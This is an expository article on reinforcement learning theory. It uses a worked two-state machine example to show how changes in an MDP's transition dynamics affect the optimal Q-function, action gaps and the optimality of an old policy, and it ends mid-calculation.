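# When a change in an environment's dynamics makes an optimal policy suboptimal

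## Background: policies, Q-functions and the Bellman operator

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each step, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state that depends partly on the action and partly on chance. A policy gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. An optimal policy earns at least as much expected reward as any other policy, whatever state the agent starts from. The theory goes back to Richard Bellman's work on dynamic programming in the 1950s and underlies reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward.

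A policy is optimal with respect to a particular environment. Engineers might train a controller in a simulator and run it on a robot with stiffer joints, or a planner might work out a course of action in an approximate model and carry it out in the real system. The actions and the goal may be the same in both environments, but the dynamics differ. The dynamics are the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The old policy may or may not remain optimal after they change.

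### A machine with two states

Suppose a machine is either Working or Broken. At each step while it is Working, its owner can run it hard, for a reward of 1 and a probability p of breaking it, or gently, for a reward of 0.8 and no risk of breaking it. When it is Broken, the only action is repair, which takes one step, gives no reward and always succeeds. *Dynamic Programming* (Sargent and Stachurski, 2024) describes a more realistic problem of this kind, which John Rust studied in 1987. The superintendent of a bus workshop decides each period whether to replace an engine, where replacement is costly but delay risks a failure.

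The example MDP consists of two states, three state-action pairs, a reward and next-state probabilities for each pair, and a discount factor γ. The discount factor is a number below 1 that multiplies the reward once for each step into the future. Here γ = 0.9, so a reward two steps away is multiplied by 0.81, and a reward of 1 per step forever has a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. This total equals 1/(1−γ) and is called the effective horizon because, as the lecture notes *MDP Basics* explain, the number of steps one has to add up to get the total nearly right grows roughly in proportion to it.

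The value function V^π gives the expected discounted reward from each state under a policy π. If the owner always runs the machine gently, a reward of 0.8 per step forever is worth 8 from Working. The value from Broken is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, because the repair step comes first and earns no reward. V* is the value function under an optimal policy. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, restate the classical result that some optimal policy depends only on the current state, and *MDP Basics* adds that this policy can be deterministic. This leaves two candidates for the machine, always running it hard and always running it gently.

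The optimal Q-function, Q*(s,a), is the expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. V*(s) is the largest Q*-value in state s. A policy is greedy with respect to a Q-function if it always picks the action with the highest Q-value. The action gap in a state is the difference in Q* between the best action and the second best.

### The Bellman operator

The definition of Q* looks circular, since it refers to acting optimally, which is the thing to be found. The Bellman operator T turns the circle into a calculation. It takes any table of Q-values, right or wrong, and replaces each entry by the reward now plus the discounted best entry at the next state:

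(TQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) · max Q(s′,a′)

The sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. For the machine, write v for the larger of the two current entries in Working. The operator then does this:

new Q(Working, hard) = 1 + 0.9 × [(1−p) · v + p · Q(Broken, repair)]

new Q(Working, gentle) = 0.8 + 0.9 · v

new Q(Broken, repair) = 0.9 · v

Jamieson, in lecture slides on statistical reinforcement learning, states the theorem that a table Q equals Q* exactly when T leaves it unchanged, and that the greedy policy for Q* is optimal. Value iteration therefore looks for the table that T leaves unchanged, its fixed point, by starting with zeros and applying T repeatedly. With p = 0.1, the first four rounds are as follows.

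| Round | Working, hard | Working, gentle | Broken, repair | Hard minus gentle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.000 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 1.810 | 1.700 | 0.900 | 0.110 |
| 3 | 2.547 | 2.429 | 1.629 | 0.118 |
| 4 | 3.210 | 3.092 | 2.292 | 0.117 |

The "hard" entry in round 4, for instance, is 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 2.547 + 0.1 × 1.629) = 3.210.

The final value of that entry is 9.174, so after four rounds the iteration has covered about a third of the distance. But the last column, the advantage of "hard" over "gentle", is already correct to three decimals. This advantage is 0.2 in immediate reward, minus 0.09 times the difference in value between a working machine and a broken one. Errors in that difference shrink to 9% of their size in each round, while errors in the general level of the table shrink only to about 90%. The greedy policy has been correct since round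 1. Farahmand (2011) set out to explain the same effect in larger problems, where practitioners often see an agent perform close to the optimum while its estimated Q-function is still far from Q*.

### Why the iteration always arrives

Measure the distance between two Q-functions by the maximum norm, ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖, which is the largest absolute difference between them over all state-action pairs. A contraction is a map that brings any two inputs closer by at least a fixed factor. The Bellman operator is a contraction with factor γ:

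‖TQ₁ − TQ₂‖ ≤ γ ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

The proof uses the fact that the maxima of two lists differ by at most the largest difference between corresponding entries. Let b be an action that maximizes Q₁(s′,·). Then max Q₁(s′,·) = Q₁(s′,b), while max Q₂(s′,·) is at least Q₂(s′,b). So the first maximum exceeds the second by at most Q₁(s′,b) − Q₂(s′,b), which is at most ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖. Swapping Q₁ and Q₂ gives the same bound in the other direction.

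Now apply T to both functions and subtract. The reward r(s,a) is the same in both and cancels, which leaves

|(TQ₁)(s,a) − (TQ₂)(s,a)| = γ |Σ P(s′|s,a) · [max Q₁(s′,·) − max Q₂(s′,·)]| ≤ γ Σ P(s′|s,a) · ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖ = γ ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

The last step uses the fact that the probabilities add up to 1. The bound holds for every state-action pair, so it also holds for the largest difference, which completes the proof.

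The factor γ cannot be improved in general. In the machine example, one application of the Bellman operator turns a table of zeros into 1, 0.8 and 0, and a table of tens into 10, 9.8 and 9, so the gap in every entry shrinks from 10 to exactly 9. The proof requires only that P consist of probabilities. A machine that breaks every second step therefore has a different Bellman operator from one that breaks every tenth, but both operators contract by the same factor of 0.9, which later makes it possible to limit how far apart their fixed points can lie.

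By Banach's fixed-point theorem, in the form that Sargent and Stachurski prove, a contraction with factor λ on a closed set of real vectors has exactly one fixed point, and after k applications the distance to it is at most λ^k times the starting distance. The fixed point is unique because if Q and Q′ are both fixed, then ‖Q − Q′‖ = ‖TQ − TQ′‖ ≤ γ ‖Q − Q′‖, and since γ is below 1 the distance must be zero. It exists because each round moves the table by at most γ times as much as the round before, so the movements are bounded by a geometric series and the table converges. For the machine, starting from zeros, the theorem guarantees an error below 0.0005 by round 94. Starting from tens, or any other numbers, leads to the same table.

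These results are well established. *CertRL* (2020) contains a formal proof that value iteration converges, written in the proof checker Coq, and *TorchLean* (2026) formalizes the contraction property in another proof checker, Lean.

### The solution at p = 0.1

For a problem this small nobody needs 94 rounds. Suppose that running the machine hard is best. Then V*(Broken) = 0.9 · V*(Working), and

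V*(Working) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.9 · V*(Working) + 0.1 × 0.9 · V*(Working)] = 1 + 0.891 · V*(Working)

This gives V*(Working) = 1/0.109 = 9.174 and V*(Broken) = 8.257. The supposition holds because Q*(Working, gentle) = 0.8 + 0.9 × 9.174 = 9.057, which is less than 9.174. The table is therefore a fixed point and, by Banach's theorem, the only one, so "always hard" is the optimal policy, with an action gap of 0.117.

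Sargent and Stachurski argue in two steps that the greedy policy for the fixed point is optimal. First, following the greedy policy for one step and then collecting the fixed-point values gives back the fixed-point values, so they are exactly what the greedy policy earns. Second, any other policy gets at most as much out of each step as the maximizing choice does, so its value cannot be higher.

An owner who runs the machine gently once and hard from then on gets 9.057, while one who always runs it gently gets 8. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) makes the same point with an agent that can eat cake, which is pleasant now and harmful later. The optimal Q-value of eating is the value of eating once and then abstaining, which no stationary policy does. For the machine, one gentle step lowers the value by 0.117. Over an effective horizon of 10, that loss at every step adds up to 1.174, which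 is the difference between 9.174 and 8.

### What changes and what stays fixed

Throughout, the two environments have the same states, actions, discount factor γ and reward function r(s,a). They differ only in their dynamics, which are P before the change and P′ after it. Research on transferring policies between environments often makes the same assumption. For example, *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers two MDPs that differ only in their transition probabilities.

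The words "as a function of state and action" matter here. *RIFT* (2026), a paper on learning a policy for one environment largely from data recorded in another, warns that a single rule for scoring transitions can produce different expected rewards for the same state and action once the dynamics change. For example, if running the machine hard gave a reward of 1 only in steps that the machine survives, the expected reward would be 1 − p, and every change in p would change it even though the scoring rule stayed the same. To separate changes in dynamics from changes in reward, "hard" gives a reward of 1 here whether or not the machine breaks.

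The usual measure of how much the dynamics have changed is the total variation distance δ, half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions:

δ = ½ Σ |P′(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)|

If p rises from 0.1 to 0.15, the distribution after "hard" goes from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.85 and 0.15, so δ = ½ × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.05. For "gentle" and "repair", δ is 0. δ is the largest change in the probability of any event concerning the next state. Some published bounds use a different convention. The lecture notes *Approximate Planning* omit the factor of one half, so their distances are twice as large, and constants need converting before they can be compared.

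### Three claims that do not follow from one another

Suppose the dynamics change from P to P′. If the old optimal policy now loses reward relative to the new optimum, then in some state it must pick an action that the new Q* ranks below another, since otherwise it would be greedy for the new Q* and therefore optimal. The ranking of actions has therefore changed, which implies that Q* has changed too. The reverse inferences, from a change in Q* to a change in ranking and from a change in ranking to a loss of reward, each need a further condition.

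A large change in Q* can leave the optimal policy unchanged, because the greedy choice depends only on the differences between Q-values in the same state. Lowering all the Q-values in a state by 5, for example, does not change the greedy choice there. A small change can alter the choice if the best two actions had nearly equal values. If no Q*-value changes by more than ε, the best action can change only in states where the action gap is at most 2ε, because the value of the best action can fall by at most ε and the value of another can rise by at most ε. Li, Adjé and colleagues (2020) note in *Fixed Points of Set-Based Bellman Operator* that V* is unique but the optimal policy in general is not. Where two actions tie, the slightest change may make one optimal policy suboptimal while another remains optimal.

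The ranking of actions can also change without making the optimal policy suboptimal. Suppose the machine had a third setting, "overdrive", which gives a reward of 1.05 and breaks the machine half the time. At p = 0.1 its Q*-value is 8.894, the lowest of the three. If better bearings cut overdrive's breakdown rate from one half to one quarter, its value rises to 9.100 and it overtakes "gentle". "Hard" is still best at 9.174, so running the machine hard remains optimal. An agent with a given starting state also loses nothing if its policy becomes suboptimal in a state that it never reaches from there.

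If the best action in a state changes, the old policy becomes suboptimal there, but the loss may be very small. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) describes how, for agents that use an estimated Q-function, a larger action gap makes a wrong choice less likely but increases the loss when one occurs. The same reasoning applies to an agent whose Q-function was exact until the environment changed, because it does not depend on the source of the error.

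The reward lost by keeping the old policy is the optimal value in the changed environment minus the old policy's value there. This loss can be zero even if the old policy earns less than before. For example, if the machine starts to break more often, an owner who runs it hard will earn less. But if running it hard is still the best choice, the loss is zero however far income falls, because no other policy would earn more.

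## A machine that breaks more often: how far the Q-function moves

Suppose the machine's bearings wear, so that running it hard now breaks it in 20% of steps instead of 10%. Gentle running and repair work as before. If running hard is still best, the calculation that gave 9.174 at p = 0.1 gives, for any p,

V*(Working) = 1/(0.1 + 0.09p)

At p = 0.2, always running the machine hard is worth 8.475. Running it gently once and hard afterwards is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 8.475 = 8.427, so running hard is still best, by 0.047. The largest change in Q* is 9.174 − 8.475 = 0.700, about six times the original action gap of 0.117. The policy is still optimal because the value of "gentle" also fell, by 0.630.

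Solving this problem twice takes little computation. In a large problem, the second solution may take a lot of computation, or the new dynamics may be known only roughly. It then helps to bound the change in Q* using the old solution alone.

### Bounds from above and below

Write T′ for the Bellman operator with the new dynamics P′, and Q*′ for its fixed point. Let D be the largest entry, over all state-action pairs, of

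|Σ (P′(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)) · V*(s′)|

In matrix notation this is |(P′ − P)V*|, the amount by which the change in dynamics alters the expected value of the next state under the old values V*. If T and T′ both act on the old table Q*, the rewards cancel in the difference and the largest entry for each next state s′ is V*(s′). The two results therefore differ by exactly γD in the maximum norm: ‖T′Q* − TQ*‖ = γD.

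For the upper bound, replace each Q-function by its operator applied to it, then add and subtract T′Q*:

‖Q*′ − Q*‖ = ‖T′Q*′ − TQ*‖ ≤ ‖T′Q*′ − T′Q*‖ + ‖T′Q* − TQ*‖ ≤ γ ‖Q*′ − Q*‖ + γD

The last step uses the fact that T′ is a contraction. Moving the first term on the right to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives

‖Q*′ − Q*‖ ≤ γ/(1−γ) · D

The lower bound uses the same ingredients in a different order. Since TQ* = Q*,

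γD = ‖T′Q* − Q*‖ ≤ ‖T′Q* − T′Q*′‖ + ‖Q*′ − Q*‖ ≤ (1+γ) ‖Q*′ − Q*‖

and so ‖Q*′ − Q*‖ ≥ γ/(1+γ) · D.

For the machine, only the row for "hard" changes. A working machine is worth 0.917 more than a broken one, so raising p by 0.1 gives D = 0.0917. The factors are 9 for the upper bound and 0.474 for the lower. The table starts from p = 0.1 and compares both bounds with the exact answer for several new breakdown rates.

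| New p | Lower bound | Actual change in Q* | Upper bound | New action gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.043 | 0.826 | 0.826 | 0.200 |
| 0.107 | 0.003 | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.112 |
| 0.2 | 0.043 | 0.700 | 0.826 | 0.047 |
| 0.25 | 0.065 | 1.011 | 1.239 | 0.016 |

The upper bound is exact when p falls to 0 and somewhat loose when p rises. At p = 0.2, each hard run loses an extra 0.9 × 0.0917 = 0.0826 in old values. Under "always hard" the owner earns 1 for each hard run and nothing for a repair, so the new value of 8.475 is also the discounted number of hard runs. Multiplying the loss per run by this number gives the actual drop in value, 0.700. The upper bound multiplies by 10 instead, as if the owner ran the machine hard at every step forever, which is what happens when p = 0.

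No larger constant in the lower bound would be valid for all problems, even though the bound looks weak here. Suppose there are two states with one action each, where the first pays 1 per step and the second pays nothing. Before the change, the agent stays wherever it starts, so the values are 10 and 0. After the change, it alternates between the two states, and the values become 5.263 and 4.737. D is 10, and both values have moved by 4.737, which equals the lower bound of 0.474 × 10 up to rounding. The change lowers the agent's return from one state and raises it from the next, so the effects partly cancel.

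A cruder upper bound uses only the total variation distance δ. The expected value of the next state can change by at most δ times the range of V*, since the change moves a probability of δ from some states to others. Without solving the problem, the owner knows that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so values lie between 0 and 10. With δ = 0.1, the bound on the change in Q* is then 9 × 0.1 × 10 = 9, about as large as the values themselves. The bound is loose only because the assumed range is too wide. With the true range of 0.917, the formula recovers 0.826. The simulation lemma, a standard result about a fixed policy under two different dynamics, has a similar form, and its dependence on the horizon matters in a later case.

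Bounds of this kind are decades old. Kern, Simroth and Zähle (2019), in *First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model*, credit Alfred Müller with showing in 1997 that, under some structural assumptions, the optimal value depends continuously on the transition probabilities. Müller also bounded the error, measuring the change with distances between probability distributions. Kolonko had earlier found similar bounds for problems whose dynamics depend on a parameter.

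### Large changes that leave Q* where it was

Together, the two bounds imply that Q* is unchanged if and only if D = 0. This means that for every state and action, the change in the next-state probabilities is orthogonal to V*, so multiplying each state's change in probability by its value and summing gives zero. This condition does not depend on the size of the change.

As an extreme case, suppose the machine has an indicator lamp that has no effect on anything, and the state includes the lamp's color. The lamp turns green after every step in the old environment and red in the new one, so the old and new next-state distributions have no state in common, and δ = 1 for every action. Q* does not move at all, but the crude bound allows it to move by 90, even though no value exceeds 10.

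D can be zero even when the states have different values. If a move that always led to a state worth 5 now leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, D is zero because the agent's objective is expected reward, which hasn't changed.

The condition leaves more freedom when there are more states. With n states, a next-state distribution has n − 1 free numbers, and requiring the change to be orthogonal to V* removes one of them, unless V* is the same in every state. The two-state machine has none left, so any change in its dynamics moves Q*. With 100 states, up to 98 numbers remain free for each state and action.

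The condition D = 0 is a special case of *value equivalence*, which *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) introduced for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions on the states, if each policy's Bellman operator gives the same result in both models when applied to any of the functions. D = 0 is the case with all policies and V* as the only function. Each further independent function removes one degree of freedom from the transition probabilities for each state and action, and with enough functions only the exact dynamics remain.

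Grimm and colleagues studied what a model with limited capacity should get right. They collected transitions with a random policy and fitted restricted transition matrices either to predict the transitions themselves, using maximum likelihood, or to reproduce Bellman updates on a chosen set of value functions. They then planned in each model and ran the resulting policy in the real environment. In a small four-room maze and a game of catching a falling object, the models fitted to Bellman updates led to better policies in every setting, most clearly when capacity was tight. One would expect this if the distance between two sets of dynamics matters less than whether the difference affects the values.

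A learner does not yet know V*. A follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), requires only that a model give each policy its correct value function. It proves that a policy optimal in such a model is also optimal in the environment, and that features like the lamp can have arbitrary dynamics in the model.

Matching the value of one policy, even the optimal one, would not be enough, because a change in dynamics can make that policy suboptimal without changing its value. By their results, the value of a fixed policy π stays the same exactly when the change is orthogonal to V^π for the actions that π takes, whatever the change is for other actions. Suppose better bearings cut the breakdown rate of the machine's overdrive setting from 0.5 to 0.1. An owner who always runs the machine hard never uses overdrive, so the value of that policy stays at 9.174.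 But one step of overdrive followed by hard running would now be worth 9.224, so the old policy is no longer optimal. D detects this change because it covers every action.

### What the action gap guarantees

Let g be the smallest action gap in any state. If no Q*-value changes by more than ε, the best action can change only in states where the gap is at most 2ε. The old policy therefore stays optimal whenever ε is less than g/2.

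We cannot relax the factor of one half without knowing more about the change. Suppose a driver can take one of two roads, which reach the destination on time with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and a diversion brings both probabilities to 0.55. Each Q-value has moved by half the original gap, so the two now tie, and any further change in the same directions makes the old choice suboptimal.

The upper bound on the change in Q* turns this into a test that doesn't require solving the changed problem. The old policy remains optimal if γ/(1−γ) · D < g/2. For the machine, g/2 is 0.0587 and the left-hand side is 8.257 times the rise in p. The test therefore shows that the old policy remains optimal if p rises by up to 0.0071, from 0.1 to just over 0.107.

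The true limit is far away. The action gap at breakdown rate p is 0.1 · V*(Working) − 0.8, which reaches zero when V*(Working) is 8. That happens at p = 0.278, a rise of 0.178 and 25 times what the test certifies. Three separate allowances multiply to this factor:

- The guarantee allows for the second-best value to rise while the best one falls, so that each has to cover only half the gap. In the machine, "gentle" never rises, which accounts for a factor of 2.
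- "Gentle" in fact falls, at 0.9 times the rate of "hard", because one gentle step leads back to the same deteriorating machine. The gap closes by only a tenth of the fall in the best value, which accounts for a factor of 10.
- The upper bound assumes that the owner runs the machine hard at all 10 discounted steps. At the threshold the discounted number of hard runs is 8, which accounts for the remaining factor of 1.25.

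The test also doesn't account for the direction of the change. If p falls, the advantage of "hard" grows, so every breakdown rate from 0 to 0.1 is safe, but the test confirms this only down to 0.093.

### Measuring the gap differently

The factor of 10 arises because Q* is calculated as if the agent acts optimally after a wrong action, so Q*(Working, gentle) changes by nearly as much as the optimal value does. The same assumption makes action gaps small. In the cake example from *Increasing the Action Gap*, eating is worse than abstaining by ε, so an estimate of Q* that is off by ε can lead an agent to eat cake at every opportunity, which is the worst policy available. Farahmand's 2011 analysis had already linked the size of action gaps to the quality of policies derived from estimated Q-functions.

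As a remedy, *Increasing the Action Gap* proposes the *consistent Bellman operator*, which differs from the ordinary operator only when an action leads back to the same state. It then values the action as if the agent had to repeat it instead of switching to the best one. The new operator preserves the optimal policies and generally lowers the values of the other actions. In the cake example with γ = 0.9, it widens the gap from ε to 1.8ε.

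The gain is much larger for the machine, because gentle running always leads back to Working. The consistent value of "gentle" is therefore 8, the value of always running gently, whatever the breakdown rate under hard running. The value of "hard" is still 9.174, so the gap is 1.174 instead of 0.117. The consistent operator is also a contraction with factor γ, so the argument for the guarantee still holds. The left-hand side of the test is unchanged and the right-hand side is ten times larger, so the test now certifies a rise in p of 0.071, up to a breakdown rate of 0.171.

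That is still below 0.278, but it shows how much of the pessimism came from the choice of Q-function. The next section applies the exact test, which avoids the problem by comparing the actions directly.

### The rate of change along a path

If the bearings wear gradually, the dynamics follow a path P_τ, where τ might stand for the breakdown rate itself or for any other quantity that indexes the change. As long as every state has a unique best action, a small change in τ leaves the optimal policy π alone. One can then differentiate the Bellman equation with the best action held fixed. With rewards constant, each entry of Q* changes for two reasons. The next-state probabilities change, and so do the values of the next states:

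dQ*/dτ = γ (dP/dτ) V* + γ P^π (dQ*/dτ)

Here P^π is the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next under π. Solving for the derivative gives

dQ*/dτ = (I − γP^π)⁻¹ · γ (dP/dτ) V*

The inverse matrix equals I + γP^π + γ²(P^π)² + …, which sums the discounted effect of the change over all future steps.

For the machine at p = 0.1, a hard run loses 0.9 × 0.917 = 0.826 per unit of p, and the discounted number of hard runs is 9.174. The derivative of V*(Working) is therefore −7.57. For a rise of 0.1 in p, this gives a predicted fall of 0.757, compared with an actual fall of 0.700. The prediction is too large because a machine that breaks more often also spends more time in repair, where the higher breakdown rate does no harm. The derivative of the action gap is −0.757, so the linear forecast is that the old policy stops being optimal when p has risen by 0.155. This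 is much closer to the true value of 0.178 than the rise certified by the gap guarantee, but the forecast does not guarantee that the old policy remains optimal up to that point.

The derivation fails at a tie because the best action changes there. Just below the threshold, p = 0.278, V*(Working) falls at a rate of 5.76 as p rises. Above the threshold, the owner runs the machine gently and V*(Working) stays at 8, so V* has a kink at the threshold but no jump. The Q*-value of "hard" keeps falling, but at a rate of only 0.72, because it now covers a single hard run. *Poisson Tangent Limits and Critical Policy Switching for Sampled Bellman Operators* (Dai and Zhang, 2026) describes the corresponding property of the Bellman operator. The operator's first-order response to a change in the value function takes a maximum over the tied actions. This response is nonlinear exactly when those actions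 lead to different next-state distributions, as "hard" and "gentle" do.

Kern and colleagues worked out a derivative of this kind for problems with a finite horizon, in which the dynamics change from P to a mixture (1−ε)P + εQ. Their motivation came from logistics, where planners often leave unlikely events out of a model because they have no data on them, and would like to know which omissions matter. They can find out by mixing in a small probability of the missing event and taking the derivative. If the machine breaks at every hard run under Q, for example, setting ε = 0.01 raises p from 0.1 to 0.109 and lowers the value by about 0.068.

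One derivative applies to a planner who chooses the best strategy again after the change, and the other to a planner who keeps the old strategy. The two are equal for the machine because "always hard" is still the best strategy at a breakdown rate of 0.109. A planner who wants to predict costs therefore needs an accurate breakdown rate, while one who only wants to choose a setting can ignore an error of this size.

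### Certified regions for drifting environments

Zhang, Imani and Lan (2026), in *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates*, combine the derivative with the gap guarantee. As an environment's rewards and dynamics drift along a path, they look for a stretch on which the optimal policy provably stays the same. They integrate a bound on how fast Q* changes to find a stretch where Q* moves by at most a chosen ε, so the smallest action gap shrinks by at most 2ε. The "gap-safe" region is the part of that stretch where the gap also stays above a chosen threshold.

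This part is sound, and it applies the half-gap argument continuously. They also note that one can ignore irrelevant states when computing the smallest gap. Otherwise, a single near-tie in a state that the agent never visits would shrink the region to almost nothing.

Some of their bounds need correcting, though. The published bound on the speed of Q* multiplies the speed of the dynamics by 1/(1−γ)², but their proof establishes the bound with 1/(1−γ), which is ten times smaller at γ = 0.9. For the machine at p = 0.1, counting Working and Broken as one unit apart, the true speed is 7.57, the bound in the proof is 8.26, and the published bound is 82.6.

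The paper's main theorem bounds the total movement of Q* by the sum of three terms. One depends on the length of the path, one on its curvature (how quickly the drift speeds up or slows down), and one on how close the actions come to a tie. The proof establishes the length term, then adds the curvature term. Because the curvature term is not negative, adding it keeps the inequality true but makes it weaker. For the tie term, the proof relies on a lemma that the paper never states.

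Neither addition is necessary. The upper bound at the start of this section compares two environments directly, so it holds even when the path between them crosses ties or isn't straight. With rewards fixed, the change in the Q-function is at most γ/(1−γ) times the length of the path. For the machine's change from 0.1 to 0.2, this bound is 0.826, while the published theorem's bound is 9.17.

The same problem affects what Zhang and colleagues call a refined, second-order region. Its formula adds a nonnegative curvature term to the first-order bound, so the region it certifies can never be larger than the first-order region. Yet they report that it was noticeably tighter in their experiments on strongly curved paths, which cannot follow from the formula as stated.

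Those experiments used a small artificial environment, a ring of states (20, for example) on which the agent can step left, step right or stay. According to the detailed description, only the rewards changed along the path, so the experiments do not test the part of the theory about dynamics.

A second set of experiments changed the dynamics. Zhang and colleagues built a wrapper for standard learning algorithms that estimates drift and action gaps from recent experience. It lowers the learning rate when the environment seems to change quickly, and slows other updates when two actions seem nearly equal in value. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing task, gravity changed during training. With noise added, a deep Q-network (DQN), which represents the Q-function with a neural network, finished with an average return of 105 without the wrapper and 263 with it. In a pendulum-balancing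 task, the wrapper raised DQN's return from −155 to −77.

The wrapper improved the final return in all twelve combinations of four tasks and three algorithms, although halfway through training on LunarLander, two of the three algorithms were doing worse with it. The agents kept learning throughout, so their scores measure how well they adapted to the changes, not how long the original policy would have remained optimal.

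*Tracking Drift* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses movement in the Q-function to decide how much an agent should explore after its environment changes. In its analysis, the best amount of randomness grows with the square root of the drift in the optimal policy. The agent cannot observe that drift, so the paper substitutes signals from the agent's value estimates. Its guarantee requires only that the substitute never be too small. For the machine, such a signal could easily be too large, because when p rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the Q-values move by up to 0.700 but the advantage of "hard" over "gentle" moves by only 0.070.

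## The same machine past its threshold: the exact test and the size of the loss

Suppose the bearings wear further, until running the machine hard breaks it in 40% of steps. Always running it hard is now worth 1/(0.1 + 0.09 × 0.4) = 7.353, while always running it gently is still worth 8. The old policy is now suboptimal, and the owner loses 0.647 by keeping it.

If there are only two policies, we can compare their values directly. But a problem with 100 states and two actions in each has more than 10³⁰ deterministic policies, so a practical test cannot evaluate every one.

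### The exact test

It is enough to evaluate the old policy in the new environment and check single deviations from it. Write V′^π for the value function of the old policy π under the new dynamics P′. Then π is suboptimal under P′ if and only if, for some state s and action b,

r(s,b) + γ Σ P′(s′|s,b) · V′^π(s′) > V′^π(s)

The left-hand side is the value of taking b once and following π afterwards.

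To prove this, suppose the inequality holds for some s and b. Let σ be the policy that takes b in s and otherwise agrees with π. Following σ for one step and π afterwards is worth at least V′^π from every state, and strictly more from s. Following σ for two steps before switching to π is worth at least as much as following it for one, because the first step is the same and the values after it are no lower. The same argument applies to each additional step. In the limit, following σ forever is worth at least V′^π from every state and strictly more from s, so π is not optimal.

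Now suppose the inequality fails for every state and action. Then π takes the best action in every state, judged by its own Q-values under P′, so the new Bellman operator T′ leaves those Q-values unchanged. By Banach's theorem, T′ has only one fixed point, Q*′, so π is greedy for Q*′ and hence optimal.

This is the policy improvement theorem. *Upper Bounds for All and Max-gain Policy Iteration Algorithms on Deterministic MDPs* (2022) states both directions of the theorem for policy iteration, an algorithm that keeps making improving switches until none is left. *Introspection Learning* (2019) applies the theorem to a pair of MDPs, as this section does.

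The only deviation to check is running the machine gently in Working. With discount factor γ, always running it hard is worth 1/((1−γ)(1+γp)) from Working. Running it gently for one step and hard from then on is better if 0.8 is more than (1−γ) times that value, i.e. more than 1/(1+γp). So "always hard" is optimal exactly when γp is at most 0.25. At γ = 0.9, this gives the threshold of 0.278 for p found earlier.

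Each hard run earns 1 and takes 1 + p steps on average, including repairs. The repair comes one step later, so discounting reduces its weight from p to γp. Hard running is therefore worth 1/(1+γp) per step, compared with 0.8 for gentle running, and gentle running is better only when γp exceeds 0.25. At p = 0.4, an owner with γ = 0.6 would still run the machine hard, because γp is 0.24. With γ at or below 0.25, no breakdown rate would make gentle running better.

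At p = 0.4 and γ = 0.9, running gently for one step and hard from then on is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 7.353 = 7.418. This is 0.065 more than the 7.353 from always running hard, so the old policy fails the test.

### The test in terms of the old action gap

Al Marjani and Proutiere (2020) needed the same test in *Adaptive Sampling for Best Policy Identification in Markov Decision Processes* to study how much data it takes for an agent to be confident which policy is best. This depends on how hard it is to tell the true environment from one in which that policy would be suboptimal, so they described all such environments.

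They rewrite the test using the old environment's action gaps. Let g be the amount by which b fell short of the best action in state s before the change. Write P_b and P′_b for the old and new next-state probabilities after b, ΔP_b for the change in them, and ΔV^π for the change in the old policy's value function. With rewards fixed, b improves on the old policy if and only if

g < γ ΔP_b V* + γ P′_b ΔV^π − ΔV^π(s)

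For the machine, the results of gentle running haven't changed, so the first term on the right is zero. The old policy's value from Working has fallen by 1.821. A gentle step delays this fall by one step, which reduces it by a tenth, or 0.182. This reduction exceeds the old gap of 0.117 by the 0.065 found above.

Hu, Hu and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Data Acquisition for Reinforcement Learning*, replace the last two terms with an upper bound that needs only the old value function and the changes in probabilities. If the resulting inequality fails, b cannot improve on the old policy. For the machine, this guarantees that "always hard" remains optimal up to p = 0.1075, barely above the 0.1071 from the half-gap argument, because the bound allows the last two terms to reach 1.9 times the fall in value when they are actually 0.1 times it. They use this loose bound because their algorithm has to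 decide repeatedly which data to collect, and the exact condition is too hard to optimize over.

Part of the difficulty is that a policy can be optimal in two environments but not in one halfway between them. Suppose a traveler can take either a bus or two trains in succession, and both journeys take equally long. The bus is on time with probability 0.2, and the train journey succeeds only if both trains are on time. If the trains are on time with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the train journey succeeds in 9% of cases. Swapping the two probabilities gives a second environment with the same success rate, so the bus is the best choice in both. Halfway between these environments, each train is on time with probability 0.5, so the train journey succeeds in 25% of cases and is better than the bus.

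Al Marjani and Proutiere give a two-state example of the same effect in which the rewards change along with the dynamics. An engineer who tests a controller only at the two ends of a range of conditions can therefore miss a failure in the middle. Testing the two ends is enough for the machine, because "always hard" is optimal at every breakdown rate from 0 to 0.278 and at no higher rate.

### Why the preference changes

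The exact test judges each action by what the old policy would earn afterwards. To find out how the new Q* ranks two actions, let a be the old best action in a state, b a rival and g the old gap between them. Their difference in Q*′ is the difference in their rewards plus γ(P′_b − P′_a)V*′, where V*′ is the new optimal value function. Separating the old probabilities and values from the changes in them gives

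Q*′(s,b) − Q*′(s,a) = −g + γ(ΔP_b − ΔP_a)V* + γ(P′_b − P′_a)(V*′ − V*)

The first term is the old preference for a. The second is the direct effect of the change in dynamics, measured in old values. The third corrects for the change in the values themselves. For "gentle" against "hard" at p = 0.4:

- The old preference contributes −0.117.
- Hard running now breaks the machine in an extra 30% of steps. In old values a breakdown makes the next state worth 0.917 less, so the direct effect is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.917 = 0.248 in favor of "gentle".
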